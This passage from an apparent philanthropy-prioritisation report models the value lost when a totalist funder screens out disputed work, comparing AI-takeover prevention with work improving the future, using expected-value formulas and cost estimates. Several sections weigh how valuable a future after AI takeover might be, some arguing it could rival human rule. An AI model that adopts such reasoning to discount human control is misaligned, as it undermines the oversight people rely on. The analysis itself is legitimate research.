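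One reader objected, much as Brauner and Grosse-Holz argued, that nearly all the value in either future would come from whoever set out to create good lives, not from by-products of economic activity. A minority could be enough. Suppose people who want to do as much good as possible own 10% of wealth, while the owners of the other 90% compete for status. The status-seekers might bid for the best land on Earth or the prettiest stars and sell their computing power cheaply, so that the 10% would end up with most of it.

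If the reader is right, R depends mainly on whether the AIs in charge would want to create good lives. Barnett answered that they might want this more than humans do, since humans don't want it very much. The reader conceded that the objection alone did not show that an AI future would be worse.

Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, gives another reason for a higher R. He expects future AI systems to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would, partly because current models are so patient and honest. But an AI that seizes power is unlikely to be typical. The forum version includes the point that AI values are much more uncertain than human ones, so the AIs that take over could be far worse than the average AI. The patience and honesty of current models are therefore weak evidence about R.

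### The case for negative value

R would be negative if the AI's future contained more suffering than happiness. The suffering worker programs and simulated creatures that Gloor describes would count against that future on the total view too. Greenblatt adds that an AI might pick up odd preferences about humans during training, and that acting on them could make the universe somewhat worse than an empty one. He thinks this is unlikely and would be much less bad than a universe designed for suffering. But even a small chance of a terrible future would make R negative if the other possible futures were worthless. For example, a 4% chance of a future worth −0.5 would make R −0.02.

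AI suffering does not always strengthen the case for preventing takeover, because humans could cause it too. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) argue that if we create AI systems that matter morally, it will be extremely hard to avoid both losing control of them and mistreating them. If AI workers would suffer equally under human and AI rule, F and R fall by the same amount, so the difference between them does not change.

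The funder also has to estimate F and R for the same worlds. In MacAskill's example of well-run and badly run worlds, a successful rescue saved a future worth only 1.9% of the best feasible one. If R were 5%, preventing takeover would therefore be harmful. But careless developers would probably also build AIs with worse values, so R should be lower in badly run worlds too. And if stopping an AI takeover would leave a human dictator in charge, F is the value of the future under that dictator.

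### Later species and aliens

Something might also replace us after an extinction that did not involve AI. A later species from Earth might settle our corner of the universe, or aliens might. MacAskill thinks there is about a 50% chance that aliens would settle it if no intelligent life from Earth did.

Suppose a later species has a 60% chance of replacing us, aliens have a 50% chance, and the two are independent. The chance that nobody replaces us is then 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%. If any replacement would do as well as we would, preventing a pandemic that killed only humans is worth 0.02 per unit of probability instead of 0.1. The 0.02 is probably too low, since a later species would have to survive its own dangerous inventions, but even a replacement half as good as us would reduce the value from 0.1 to 0.06.

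The possibility of aliens makes preventing an AI takeover look better compared with preventing a disaster that kills all life on Earth. Suppose aliens have a 50% chance of arriving if we do not settle space, would do as well as we would, and cannot dislodge anyone who gets there first. After the disaster, the expected value of our region of space is 0.05, so preventing the disaster gains 0.05. If an AI fills the region with paperclips, it shuts the aliens out and the value is zero, so preventing the takeover gains the full 0.1. If the AI and any aliens who arrive would instead split the region evenly, preventing the takeover gains 0.075.

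On Forethought's scale, where zero is the universe without intelligent life from Earth, the paperclip-making AI has a negative R because it takes space that a better alien civilisation could have used. F is also lower on this scale, because we would take some of that space too. The funder gains the same amount from preventing the takeover wherever zero is set, but she gains less from preventing a pandemic if another civilisation might replace ours. So if the AI's future would be nearly worthless, the work against takeover that only the broad screen removes could be worth several times as much, per unit of risk, as the biological work that both screens remove.

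## What the robust work is worth to a totalist

Any money the funder takes out of disputed work will go to robust work, so her loss depends on how much good the robust work does by her own standard. *Common ground for longtermists* (Baumann 2020) lists aims that people who want to reduce suffering and people who want a flourishing future can share: better values, less conflict, more careful reflection and a sounder political system. The screen also keeps worst-case AI safety, efforts to stop people from using AI to seize power, and work on how people treat AI minds. Most of this work would help a totalist mainly by raising F, the value of the future if we avoid existential catastrophe. The narrow screen keeps alignment research too, which is worth F − R to her for each unit of takeover risk it removes.

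### How the work could raise F

How good the future is will depend largely on the values of the people or machines in charge of it. Suppose 10% of all resources go to agents who use them as well as possible, and the other 90% produce nothing of value. F is then 0.1, and raising the share to 10.1% would raise F by 0.001. Forethought similarly argues that if groups divide up space in proportion to their power when settlement begins, giving better moral views slightly more influence then would make the whole future slightly better.

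For AI safety, this mainly means choosing what to align AI with. MacAskill wants a target that would lead to a good future even if the AI escaped human control, and would otherwise help society keep its options open. People can work on a small version of the problem now by deciding what values to give current models.

Baumann thinks longtermists share impartial altruism, concern for all sentient beings (possibly including digital ones) and concern for future individuals. The funder also hopes that people will create vast numbers of new happy lives. A suffering-focused adviser sees little or no value in creating such lives, so a campaign to spread totalism would fail the screen. Spreading the shared values might achieve only part of what she wants, because a civilisation that cared about every sentient being might treat its members very well but see no reason to create more of them.

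Work against conflict is more attractive to her because it raises both S and F. Baumann describes large-scale conflict as a key risk factor for s-risks and says it also makes extinction and the collapse of civilisation more likely. This work passes the screen because survival is only one of its benefits. Technology can also make compromise easier. Cultured meat, for example, would let people avoid animal suffering without changing what they eat.

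Careful reflection would help if it kept people from making permanent decisions too early. Forethought suggests a temporary ban on claiming resources in space, and regularly reauthorised treaties on digital rights and space resources. MacAskill worries that people will use AI to entrench what they already believe, but it could also make them much more curious and enlightened.

Among political dangers, Baumann is most concerned about a stable worldwide dictatorship, particularly under a leader with malevolent traits. Forethought points out that the future under a permanent dictator could range from the best possible to the worst, depending on what the dictator wanted. If that future would be worth 0.02 on average, compared with 0.10 without a dictator, then preventing the dictatorship is worth 0.08 per unit of probability, the same as preventing an AI takeover when R is 0.02. So for a totalist,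 stopping a few people from seizing permanent power with AI could be about as valuable as stopping an AI from seizing it.

If most future minds are digital, F will depend mostly on how their lives go. Early decisions about their legal rights could become permanent, and MacAskill expects some people to oppose such rights out of self-interest. The funder and her advisers would value protections that prevented digital misery, but she would also value the happy digital lives that good laws made possible. This work could reduce S, though. Bradley and Saad's dilemma suggests that some protections for AI systems would make them harder to control.

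### Preventing the worst futures

Worst-case safety tries to prevent futures that are far below zero, which a totalist counts in full. Suppose one possible future is worth −1, which makes it as bad as the best feasible future is good. A grant lowers the chance of that future by 0.1 percentage points, and a future worth 0 becomes that much more likely instead. The expected value of the future rises by

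0.001 × 1 = 0.001

With F at 0.1, raising S by a whole percentage point would add the same amount.

This gain appears in the formula V = S × F as a lower S and a higher F, because Forethought's definition counts a future worth 0 as an existential catastrophe but not a future worth −1. If S was 0.800 and F was 0.100 before the grant, the grant lowers S to 0.799 and raises F to about 0.1014. V rises from 0.080 to 0.081, but a funder who looked only at S would think the grant had done harm.

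In this example, the reduction needed depends on how bad the future would be. If the future contained suffering only as a by-product and was worth −0.1, the grant would have to reduce the chance of that future by one percentage point to do as much good. If the worst agony is ten times as intense as the greatest happiness, a future full of such agony might be worth −10, and a reduction of 0.01 percentage points would be enough.

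The probability of such a future also limits what a grant can achieve. In Pettigrew's illustration, a long and miserable future has a probability of one in ten million. If that future is worth −1, eliminating the risk would add only 0.0000001 in expected value. If the probability is 1%, cutting it by a tenth adds the full 0.001.

In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025), a written debate on a website for effective altruists, the philosopher and grantmaker Tyler John says he tends to give s-risks low priority. He expects our descendants to spend very little of their energy on things that cause suffering, whether by accident or on purpose. He is less sure about extreme cases, because maximising pleasure does not excite him much and maximising suffering sounds terrible. A totalist has to compare the amounts of pleasure and suffering regardless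 of how they sound, but John's prediction about energy use still matters to her.

Worst-case work could also raise R, the value of the future after an AI takeover. If the chance of takeover is 10%, raising R by one percentage point adds 0.001 to the expected value of the future. MacAskill thinks some people should work on making a misaligned AI's future somewhat better, although almost nobody is interested in doing so.

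### A point of F and a point of S

At MacAskill's illustrative values (S = 0.8 and F = 0.1), raising S by one percentage point adds 0.001 to the value of the future, while raising F by the same amount adds 0.008, or eight times as much.

However, S can rise by only 20 points while F can rise by 90, so a one-point rise closes a larger share of the gap in S. MacAskill therefore prefers to compare equal proportional cuts. A 1% cut in existential risk adds 0.0002, and a 1% cut in the shortfall of F adds 0.0072. The second gain is 36 times the first, the same ratio as for solving each problem completely.

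| S | F | Value of a point of F, in points of S | Value of a 1% cut in the shortfall, in 1% cuts in existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.50 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 0.80 | 0.10 | 8 | 36 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 19 | 361 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 99 | 9,801 |

MacAskill misprints the two gains behind the last figure as 0.0001 and 0.9801, when they should be 0.000001 and 0.009801. The printed values are both 100 times too large, so the ratio of 9,801 is still right. He leans towards the higher ratios and, allowing for uncertainty, puts the overall difference in scale at a factor of about 100.

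The ratios are high mainly because F is low, and the total view gives a reason to expect that. In Tremlett's symposium, MacAskill describes a large, happy and peaceful society that never leaves the solar system and ends in about five billion years. Around 10^22 stars are within reach, so a civilisation that used them all equally well could be more than 10^22 times as large. A totalist would have to prefer a one in 10^22 chance of that larger civilisation, with near-term extinction otherwise, to the certainty of the smaller one. MacAskill considers this the most serious problem for classical utilitarianism. If the best feasible future uses all the reachable stars, the smaller civilisation is worth so little by comparison that it counts as an existential catastrophe on Forethought's scale.

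### Neglectedness and tractability

These ratios measure the size of each problem, but the funder needs to know what an extra dollar would do. She can work this out by multiplying three quantities: the good done by solving 1% of the problem, the share of the problem that 1% more resources would solve, and the percentage by which her dollar increases the resources. Effective altruists call these scale, tractability and neglectedness.

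MacAskill guesses that work on F is 10 to 100 times more neglected than work on S. Most people do not want to die, so he expects governments to spend more on preventing catastrophes as the dangers become clearer. The kind of official valuation that Shulman and Thornley use, here about $10 million per life, implies that the United States should be willing to pay more than $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1% chance of everyone in it dying. In the symposium, Tremlett objects that the $10 million figure is meant for much smaller decisions. That weakens the trillion-dollar estimate, but most people still care far more about their own survival than about how people will use distant galaxies.

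Robust work is probably less neglected than work on F as a whole, because work supported by many moral views is likely to attract other funders. MacAskill notes that plenty of people already want to prevent authoritarian rule, although very few work on AI-enabled military coups. In a comment on Hutchinson's post, he estimates that AI safety still gets 10 to 100 times as much money and labour, adjusted for quality, as work to prevent extreme concentrations of human power through AI.

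He also guesses that work on F is 10 to 100 times less tractable. A company can stockpile protective equipment alone, and a foundation can pay for alignment research, but rules for space or AI rights need governments to agree. Some decisions will come late in AI development, when AI systems may be able to do the work and early human efforts may prove irrelevant. New fields also take years to become useful. MacAskill says the most neglected areas look better if artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at nearly all intellectual work, is at least three years away. He first published that in August 2025, so some of that time has passed.

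On the other side, he argues that tractability usually varies less than scale or neglectedness. Suppose each doubling of resources solves a tenth of a typical problem. A single doubling would solve a problem ten times easier, so few large and neglected problems can be that easy. Solving even a tenth of a problem ten times harder would take about a thousand times the resources. He finds the history of AI safety more persuasive. About a decade ago he doubted that anyone could do much about AI takeover, but research and new organisations have since made the field workable, and he expects the same to happen with work on F.

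MacAskill concludes that neglectedness and tractability roughly cancel out. If they do, only the difference in scale matters, and an extra dollar spent on F does about 36 times as much good as one spent on S, or 100 times on his broader estimate. He claims only that work on F and work on S are comparable in value, because he is so unsure about tractability. Within his ranges, neglectedness and tractability together could multiply the 36 by anything from 0.1 to 10, which gives a ratio between 3.6 and 360. Work on F would do less good per dollar than work on S only if it were less tractable than he thinks or the other estimates were too high.

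### What people in the field think

Nobody has measured how tractable this work is, and people who have thought about it disagree. In March 2025, users of the EA Forum, the website that hosted the symposium, spent a week debating whether extra effort should go to preventing extinction or to improving the futures in which we survive. Tremlett's *Discussion Thread* (2025) collects their reasons. One user, Buck, thought improving good futures was probably more important but much less tractable. Another suspected the difference in tractability was not very large.

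Tremlett doubted that anyone could do much to improve the future except by preventing extinction. He also thought that more moral views recommend preventing extinction than recommend any other way he had seen of shaping the future. The funder's advisers believe almost the reverse. Both can be right, because a project that most moral views recommend can still fail a screen that rejects any project that even one plausible view opposes.

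The debaters were also answering different questions. The debate defined "extinction" as the end of all intelligent life from Earth, so an AI that killed every human and carried on might not count. One participant ignored this definition because it was so different from the ordinary meaning. Another, Owen Cotton-Barratt, followed it and concluded that nearly all work on existential risk from AI counts as making the future better.

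In a comment on Hutchinson's post, MacAskill reported a survey he ran at the Existential Security Summit in February 2026, which asked people there where they would send a highly capable person who could work on anything. They ranked human concentration of power through AI first and misaligned AI second. AI's effects on reasoning and coordination tied for third with governance after AGI, ahead of biological risk. AI wellbeing and rights came seventh, and space governance came last of nine. Only 16 people answered, and MacAskill warns that they were probably not representative. The survey shows that some specialists take this work seriously, but it doesn't measure how much good the work does.

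### Which improvements pass the screen

The factor of 36 applies to all work on F, but the screen excludes some of it. MacAskill is mainly interested in making good futures even better. On a suffering-focused view, turning a happy civilisation into an ecstatic one ten times as large does little or no good, and creating more minds might do harm because some of them would be miserable.

With F at 0.1, the shortfall is 90 percentage points. Suppose only five of those points come from misery, tyranny and other things worth preventing on every view on the list, while the other 85 come from good futures falling short of the best ones. Eliminating the five points would add 0.8 × 0.05, or 0.04, which is twice the 0.02 from eliminating all existential risk. With this invented split, the factor falls from 36 to 2.

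That may be too low, because the screen applies to whole projects. Stopping a dictator could prevent a great deal of suffering and also leave open the possibility of a vast happy civilisation. A suffering-focused adviser would approve the project for the first benefit, and the funder could count both. But the funder could not support a project whose only purpose was to fill more galaxies with happy minds.

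In Tremlett's symposium, Michael St Jules, who holds a person-affecting view, prefers improving the future to preventing extinction. He points out that preventing extinction would save billions of people, but the number of future beings whose lives could go better or worse may be astronomical.

MacAskill objects that almost anything we do changes which people are born, so we usually cannot make particular future people better off. St Jules replies that on a "wide" person-affecting view, it is better if a happier person exists instead of a different, less happy one. Work to improve the quality of future lives therefore passes the screen, provided it doesn't also create more minds or otherwise conflict with a suffering-focused view.

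The screen also divides work differently from S and F. MacAskill counts preventing an AI takeover under S if the AI's future would be worthless, but the narrow screen keeps alignment research, so a funder who used it could still fund much of the work that counts under S. A funder who used the broad screen would stop funding takeover prevention altogether, so she would depend far more on the estimates for F.

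### Whether early influence lasts

Hutchinson's worry that most early influence fades applies to nearly all of this work. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen shares this worry in Tremlett's symposium, because later generations can undo a change in values unless something locks it in.

With S at 0.8 and F at 0.1, a one-point rise in F with a one-in-eight chance of lasting is worth as much as a one-point rise in S that is certain to last. This comparison holds only if survival lasts, which depends on humanity getting through a time of perils.

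Forethought expects two developments to make changes last much longer than before. First, people could have AGI systems enforce a constitution. An AI system can copy itself exactly, store backups in many places and compare its current goals with an earlier version, so the institution need not change as staff die and are replaced. Second, groups could divide up the stars. The distances between stars may make a star system easy to defend even against a much stronger attacker, so the first groups to arrive could hold their territory and keep their values there indefinitely.

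Smaller changes could matter by influencing those larger ones. For example, a dictator might start with enough power to rule for ten years, use that time to secure another twenty, and then gain permanent control because AGI arrives before they end. Forethought thinks some kind of permanent lock-in this century is reasonably likely, and at least as likely as extinction. In the symposium, Mogensen's gut reaction is that extinction is at least as likely as lock-in, though he says he hasn't thought about it much.

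Hutchinson agrees that immortality would remove one thing that has brought down dictatorships. But new technology has often upset the balance of power, and AI will probably bring a lot of it at once. She also suggests that if technology keeps improving, later spacecraft might overtake the first ones sent to the stars. She questions, though, whether her intuitions about ordinary history apply to a world that AI has made unrecognisable.

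As Forethought points out, if only extinction has lasting effects, the case for preventing AI takeover is weaker too, because a takeover would not end the civilisation that humans began and its effects would also fade. Someone who replies that an AI could preserve its goals forever has accepted one of the main ways in which human values or institutions might become permanent. Doubts about persistence therefore reduce the value of robust work most relative to preventing the end of all intelligent life, and much less relative to preventing AI takeover.

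### Are there only two kinds of future?

Another objection is that there may be little room for improvement between a worthless future and a near-best one. Bostrom wrote that existential risk is a more useful concept if likely futures fall fairly sharply into very good ones and very bad ones. Forethought calls a precise version of this idea Dichotomy, the claim that almost all possible futures have either close to zero value or close to some very high value, and that nothing we do can produce one outside these two groups.

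If the groups were at 0 and 1, every future that avoided existential catastrophe would be near-best. To keep the value of the future at 0.08, S would have to be about 0.08 and F about 1. F would have no room to rise, so only work that raised S would be worth doing. Robust work could still raise S, because better values or a sounder political system could make a near-best future more likely. Dichotomy would mainly weaken the case for projects that could make the future only slightly better.

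One argument for it is that any reasonably good civilisation will keep improving until it is close to the best. Once people are rich enough, they have little left to buy for themselves, so even those with a weak desire to do good may spend most of their wealth on doing good. Forethought replies that some selfish desires never run out. People may want to live as long as possible, and if many of them each want to be the richest person alive, no amount of wealth will satisfy them all. Other people might devote their wealth to a mistaken moral ideal, such as building endless temples to their god. An immortal dictator who suspected that moral arguments would change his mind could refuse to hear them.

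A second argument is that value has an upper limit, and any flourishing civilisation would come close to it. The total view sets no limit on value except what the universe can hold, so the funder cannot use this argument.

The third argument, which is more serious for her, is that the best use of resources may create so much more value than other likely uses that they are nearly worthless by comparison. If wellbeing is pleasure, for example, the best use might be whatever computer produces the most pleasure per unit of energy. The novelist Fyodor Dostoevsky wrote that a few seconds of the joy he felt with his epilepsy were worth ten years of life. In one survey, more than half of respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But the intensity of many sensations rises much more slowly than the strength of the stimulus, which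 suggests a narrower range of intensity. Forethought takes no position on whether the best uses are that much better than the rest.

Even if they are, different groups may control different parts of space. If a tenth of the resources go to the best use and the rest produce almost nothing, the future is worth about 0.1. Its value could be anywhere between 0 and 1, depending on that share, and people could improve it a little at a time. This reply seems strong to me on the total view, because a totalist values each additional region that people use well as much as the last.

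Forethought also argues that if a two-group distribution and a spread-out distribution are both plausible, their average is spread out. This doesn't hold if the best futures would be far better in the two-group case, because those futures would then dominate the average. But the same reasoning would give still more weight to theories on which the best futures are even better, with no obvious place to stop.

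Dichotomy also leaves out futures whose value is far below zero. If a future worth −1 is a real possibility, shifting 0.1 percentage points of probability from it to an empty future, worth 0, adds 0.001 to expected value, however the good futures are distributed.

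## Calculating the loss

A grant against AI takeover helps the totalist by making it more likely that people keep control of the future, while most robust grants help her by making that future better. To calculate what she loses by applying the screen, she has to measure both benefits on one scale. This report introduces a model that does so. It uses published figures where they exist, but several inputs are guesses, so it shows what the loss depends on better than it shows how large the loss is.

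### The break-even point

S is the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, F is the value of the future if we avoid it, and R is the value of the future after an AI takeover. If takeover is the only catastrophe in question, a small rise in S adds F − R per unit of probability, and a small rise in F adds S per unit. A dollar of robust work therefore does as much good as a dollar of disputed work when

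S × (gain in F) = (F − R) × (gain in S)

With MacAskill's illustrative values (S = 0.8 and F = 0.1) and R at 0, the robust dollar breaks even if it raises F by one eighth as many points as the disputed dollar raises S. This break-even ratio falls to one sixteenth if R is 0.05 and rises to about one seventh if R is −0.02. If preventing takeover mostly saves badly run worlds, where the future is worth 1.9% of the best feasible one, the ratio is about one fortieth.

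A small donor needs only this rule. Her money is too little to change what the next dollar would do in either field, so she should give all of it to the better one. She loses nothing by applying the screen if robust work is at or above the break-even point. If it is below, she loses the difference in good done between the two fields. For example, if R is 0 and a robust dollar raises F by only a twentieth as many points as a disputed dollar raises S, the robust dollar does 40% as much good, and she loses 60% of the good she could have done.

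### What it costs to reduce the risk

To apply the rule, the funder needs to know how many points her money buys. Published figures usually give the cost of reducing existential risk by one basis point, which is a hundredth of a percentage point. Sempere (2026), in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, warns that these figures often measure different things. Some are estimates of how much a basis point is worth, and others are estimates of how cheaply someone can buy one. He once estimated that good headphones were worth at least $6,000 to him, but excellent ones cost less than $500. Open Philanthropy, a large foundation now called Coefficient Giving, has used a figure of $20 billion per basis point. Sempere thinks that was the price at which global health would become the better buy, and a funder choosing among AI projects should expect to pay far less.

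He published his own estimates in July 2026 but made them a few years earlier for SoGive, which advises donors. His benchmark is funding for talented PhD students in technical AI safety. He guesses that the whole AI safety community has cut existential risk by between 0.01% and 2%. He also guesses that it has 300 to 10,000 members, who each cost $70,000 to $150,000 a year and have worked for three to seven years on average. These ranges put the cost of reducing existential risk by one basis point between $1.8 million and $1.25 billion, with a median of about $27 million. SoGive's editors suspected that the community was smaller and had achieved more than he estimated, which would lower the cost per basis point, but they also suspected that each member cost more.

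Other estimates are mostly higher. In 2024, Grilo collected various people's minimum standards for funding a grant, and the median works out at about $460 million per basis point. These standards don't measure what any project achieved. Clatterbuck (2024), in *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk*, reports that researchers in surveys typically expect an effective project to remove between 0.1 and 10 basis points per billion dollars, or $100 million to $10 billion per basis point.

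The word "effective" matters because many projects will do nothing and some will backfire. In one of Clatterbuck's scenarios, a project has a 20% chance of having any effect and, if it has one, a 55% chance that the effect is good. If a bad effect is half as large as a good one, a project that removes 10 basis points of risk per billion dollars when it works removes only 0.65 on average. The cost of a basis point then rises from $100 million to about $1.5 billion.

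Sempere also quotes the default settings of a Rethink Priorities model, in which $8–20 billion reduces existential risk by 0.6%. He gives this as $1.6–4 million per basis point, but 0.6% is 60 basis points, so the cost should be $133–333 million per basis point. The oldest cost estimate here is from 2021, when a forum user called Linch put the figure at $100 million to $1 billion per basis point, based on a gut feeling about the grants then available.

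The last column of this table is an original calculation of the highest cost per basis point of F at which robust work breaks even. When R is 0, this is eight times the cost of a basis point of S.

| Estimate | Basis | Cost of a basis point of S | Break-even cost of a basis point of F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sempere, published 2026 | Guesses about the AI safety community's record | $27 million (median) | $210 million |
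| Grilo, 2024 | Median of other people's funding standards | $460 million | $3.7 billion |
| Clatterbuck, 2024 | Surveys of researchers, for projects that work | $100 million–$10 billion | $800 million–$80 billion |
| Rethink Priorities, 2023 model | Default settings for a hypothetical project | $133–333 million | $1.1–2.7 billion |
| Linch, 2021 | Gut feeling | $100 million–$1 billion | $800 million–$8 billion |

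The top of Clatterbuck's range is probably too expensive to be worth considering. Sempere imagines a project that employs 10 to 100 million people for 5 to 50 years and reduces a risk from 100% to zero, at a cost of about $3 billion per basis point. If a project costs much more than this per basis point, even the whole world could not solve the problem by scaling it up.

Sempere's median, on the other hand, is probably too low for a new grant, because it is an average over everything the community has done and the best opportunities tend to get money first. Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund* adjusts for the same problem with a charity that campaigns against cages for hens. It cuts one estimate of the charity's average results from 2015 to 2024 by 70% to guess what money would achieve in 2026. The same cut in results would raise Sempere's median to about $89 million.

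Nobody seems to have published a comparable price for a basis point of F. Even estimates for ordinary AI safety grants are rare. A contributor to the online discussion *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* says that few people have the skill to make them, and that publishing criticism of colleagues in a small field takes a thick skin. Large funders can also show donors their analyses privately, so they gain little by publishing them.

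### Rethink Priorities' cross-cause model

Rethink Priorities built the most developed model for comparing such grants, which it released in 2023 and has since rebuilt. The 2023 version took 150,000 random samples of its inputs and calculated what a project would achieve under each. Rethink Priorities found that, over a long future, this was too few samples to tell whether a project to reduce existential risk did good or harm on average. The estimated average switched between positive and negative from one run to the next and became stable only after billions of samples.

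How long our descendants last and how fast they spread through space were the inputs that mattered most. The model treated its inputs as independent, which could be a serious mistake. If projects were more likely to backfire in the worlds where humanity can spread fastest, their expected value might be massively negative.

The current version, which Rethink Priorities launched alongside a new fund in May 2026, assumes a budget of $200 million and a time of perils. It scores each fund under 14 combinations of moral and empirical views. Five of these, which together carry 30% of the weight, ignore effects more than a hundred years away. Under the other nine, giving almost any weight to effects beyond 500 years results in a very large score for work on existential risk. A total utilitarian longtermist would count those effects in full.

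The funder can't use either version to calculate what it would lose by applying the screen. The 2023 model left out projects to improve institutions or widen moral concern, and the 2026 model doesn't yet cover the protection of democracy, so both lack much of the robust work. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* also warns that the split of extinction risk between AI, pandemics and nuclear war is uncertain, and that small changes to it can shift a large part of the budget.

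### Dividing a whole budget

Each dollar a large funder adds to a field does a little less good than the one before. Rethink Priorities' model accounts for this by allocating money in $2 million increments and lowering a fund's score after each increment it receives. A simpler method is to assume that the good done grows with the square root of spending, so four times the money does twice the good.

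Let a be the good that the funder's whole budget would do in disputed work, and b the good it would do in robust work. If she spends a share x on disputed work, the total is

a√x + b√(1 − x)

The best choice of x is a²/(a² + b²), which gives a total of √(a² + b²). Under the screen x is 0, so the total is b. The share of value she loses is therefore

1 − b/√(a² + b²)

This formula leaves out that robust work can also reduce the risk of takeover, since an AI that people can correct or switch off is less likely to seize control. If a robust dollar does 30% as much against takeover as a disputed dollar, on top of its other effects, b in the formula becomes b + 0.3a.

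| Value of disputed work | Best share for disputed work, without spillover | Loss without spillover | Loss with 30% spillover |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = b/10 | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| a = b/2 | 20% | 11% | 8% |
| a = b | 50% | 29% | 21% |
| a = 2b | 80% | 55% | 38% |
| a = 10b | 99% | 90% | 63% |

The loss is small until the disputed work becomes the more valuable option, then grows quickly. Spillover reduces the loss most where it would otherwise be largest. A spillover of 30% caps the loss at about 71%, however valuable the disputed work is.

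The square root exaggerates the benefit of splitting the funder's budget, because it leaves out what other people already spend on both kinds of work. Suppose they spend ten times her budget on each, and let a and b be what her whole budget would add to what their spending achieves. Her money then barely changes the return on further spending, so she is almost in the small donor's position. If a equals b, she loses about 1% instead of 29%. If a is ten times b, she still loses 90%, because she would have put everything into disputed work.

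### Three cases

The cases below are also original calculations. In each, the funder has $100 million, S is 0.8, F is 0.1 and R is 0. Spending her whole budget would lower the probability of AI takeover by one basis point. That price is above Sempere's median but at the low end of Clatterbuck's range. The reduction adds 0.0001 × 0.1 to the value of the future, or 10 millionths of the value of the best feasible future.

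In the first case, she applies the narrow screen, which drops only work whose sole benefit is human survival. The disputed work is protection against an AI-designed pathogen that could kill everyone. Spending her budget on it would lower that risk by a tenth of a basis point. Extinction would rarely leave no successor, because another species or aliens might replace humans, so preventing it is worth only 0.06 per unit of probability, and the gain is 0.6 millionths. She can still fund alignment, worth 10 millionths, and other robust work, worth 1 millionth. With square-root returns, the best mixture of the two is worth √(10² + 1²), or 10.05 millionths.

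In the second case, F is hard to change and she applies the broad screen, which drops all work to prevent takeover. Her budget adds one eightieth as many points to F as it could have added to S, which is a tenth of what she needs to break even. Robust work is then worth 1 millionth.

The third case has the same broad screen, but F is easier to change. Her budget raises F by a quarter as many points as it could have raised S, and this gain is worth 20 millionths.

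| | Narrow screen | Broad screen, F hard to change | Broad screen, F easier to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed work alone (millionths) | 0.6 | 10 | 10 |
| Best portfolio the screen allows (millionths) | 10.05 | 1 | 20 |
| Best unrestricted portfolio (millionths) | 10.07 | 10.05 | 22.4 |
| Share lost | 0.2% | 90% | 11% |
| Share lost with 30% spillover | Not applied | 63% | 8% |

(The broad screen removes the work on pathogens too, but including it would add less than a tenth of a percentage point to either loss.)

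The narrow screen loses little here mainly because it does not exclude alignment work. The loss would be larger if the survival work were better than assumed. It would be 14% if survival work removed as much risk as alignment work does for the same resources, and 29% if there were also no chance of a successor.

MacAskill's estimates help show how likely the other two cases are. They put work on F ahead by a factor of 36. That factor fell to 2 in the invented example, which counted only the improvements every moral view would want. The third case uses the same factor of 2, since robust work does twice as much good as disputed work. The loss in that case is zero if other people already spend ten times her budget on each kind of work.

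The second case uses a factor of 0.1, which is more pessimistic than anything in his range. With the lowest tractability he thinks plausible and the least help from neglectedness, the factor of 2 falls to 0.2. But his range is a guess, and someone who doubts that anyone can improve the future except by preventing catastrophe would choose an even lower figure.

A small percentage can still be a large number of lives. If the best feasible future contained only 10^16 good lives, Bostrom's figure for a humanity that never leaves Earth, the loss would be about 180 million lives in the first case, 90 billion in the second and 24 billion in the third. The risk of extinction in later centuries would reduce these numbers, perhaps enormously, but not the percentages.

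### Which input matters most

The next table starts at the break-even point, where the funder loses 29%, and changes one input at a time.

| Input | Change | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Points of F that robust work gains for each point of S that disputed work gains | From 1/80 to 1.25, starting at 1/8 | From 90% to 0.5% |
| F | From 0.50 to 0.01, starting at 0.10 | From 80% to 0.5% |
| R | From −0.02 to 0.10, starting at 0 | From 36% to zero |
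| Value of the futures that preventing takeover saves | 1.9% instead of 10% | 1.8% |
| S | From 0.65 to 0.99, starting at 0.80 | From 37% to 22% |
| Good done by doubling the money | 1.19 times as much to 1.74 times, starting at 1.41 | From 41% to 13% |
| Spillover | 30% instead of none | 21% |

The loss is most sensitive to how far robust work can move F compared with how far disputed work can move S. This input also has the least evidence behind it. The table varies it by a factor of ten in each direction, which is the most that neglectedness and tractability could shift the comparison on MacAskill's estimates. The loss is next most sensitive to the expected value of F. Someone who gives up work on survival loses a great deal if they expect surviving futures to be worth half of the best feasible one, but almost nothing if they expect 1%.

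A higher R can remove the loss altogether. A slightly negative R adds little to the loss, but a very negative one would add much more. If an AI's future were worth −0.5, the loss would be 84%.

The table omits the absolute cost of a basis point because it doesn't affect the percentage as long as the costs of robust and disputed work rise and fall together. Sempere's and Clatterbuck's estimates can therefore differ by a factor of a hundred without changing the share she loses. Their disagreement matters only if it is specific to AI takeover and doesn't extend to how hard it is to improve the future.

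### If other funders step in

The funder loses less if someone else would pay for the disputed projects she drops. In the second case, if other funders would replace half of her grants to these projects, her disputed money adds 5 millionths instead of 10, and the loss falls from 90% to 80%. If they would replace nine tenths, the loss falls to 29%.

Others are more likely to replace work against takeover than most robust work, because people want to survive. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones values avoiding a 1% risk of death at $100,000 per person. In most of his model's scenarios, this justifies spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk from AI, even if future generations count for nothing. For the United States, 1% of GDP is more than $310 billion a year (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026), and some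 scenarios justify spending more than 20%.

Jones also says the right amount is far more than anyone spends now. His result shows that governments have a reason to step in, but it doesn't show that they will, so a safety group that loses its grant this year can't count on government money to pay salaries.

Foundations might replace the funder's money sooner. MacAskill expects Open Philanthropy to be willing to fund work on AI takeover and pandemics, but unwilling to fund many of the areas that would improve the future. If he is right, the funder's money is easier to replace in disputed work than in robust work, so she loses less by moving it than the three cases suggest.

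If another funder takes over the totalist's alignment grants, this reduces her loss only if the money would otherwise have gone to something less valuable by her standard. If a foundation pays for the grants by cancelling equally good alignment grants elsewhere, her loss is the same as if no one had replaced her funding.

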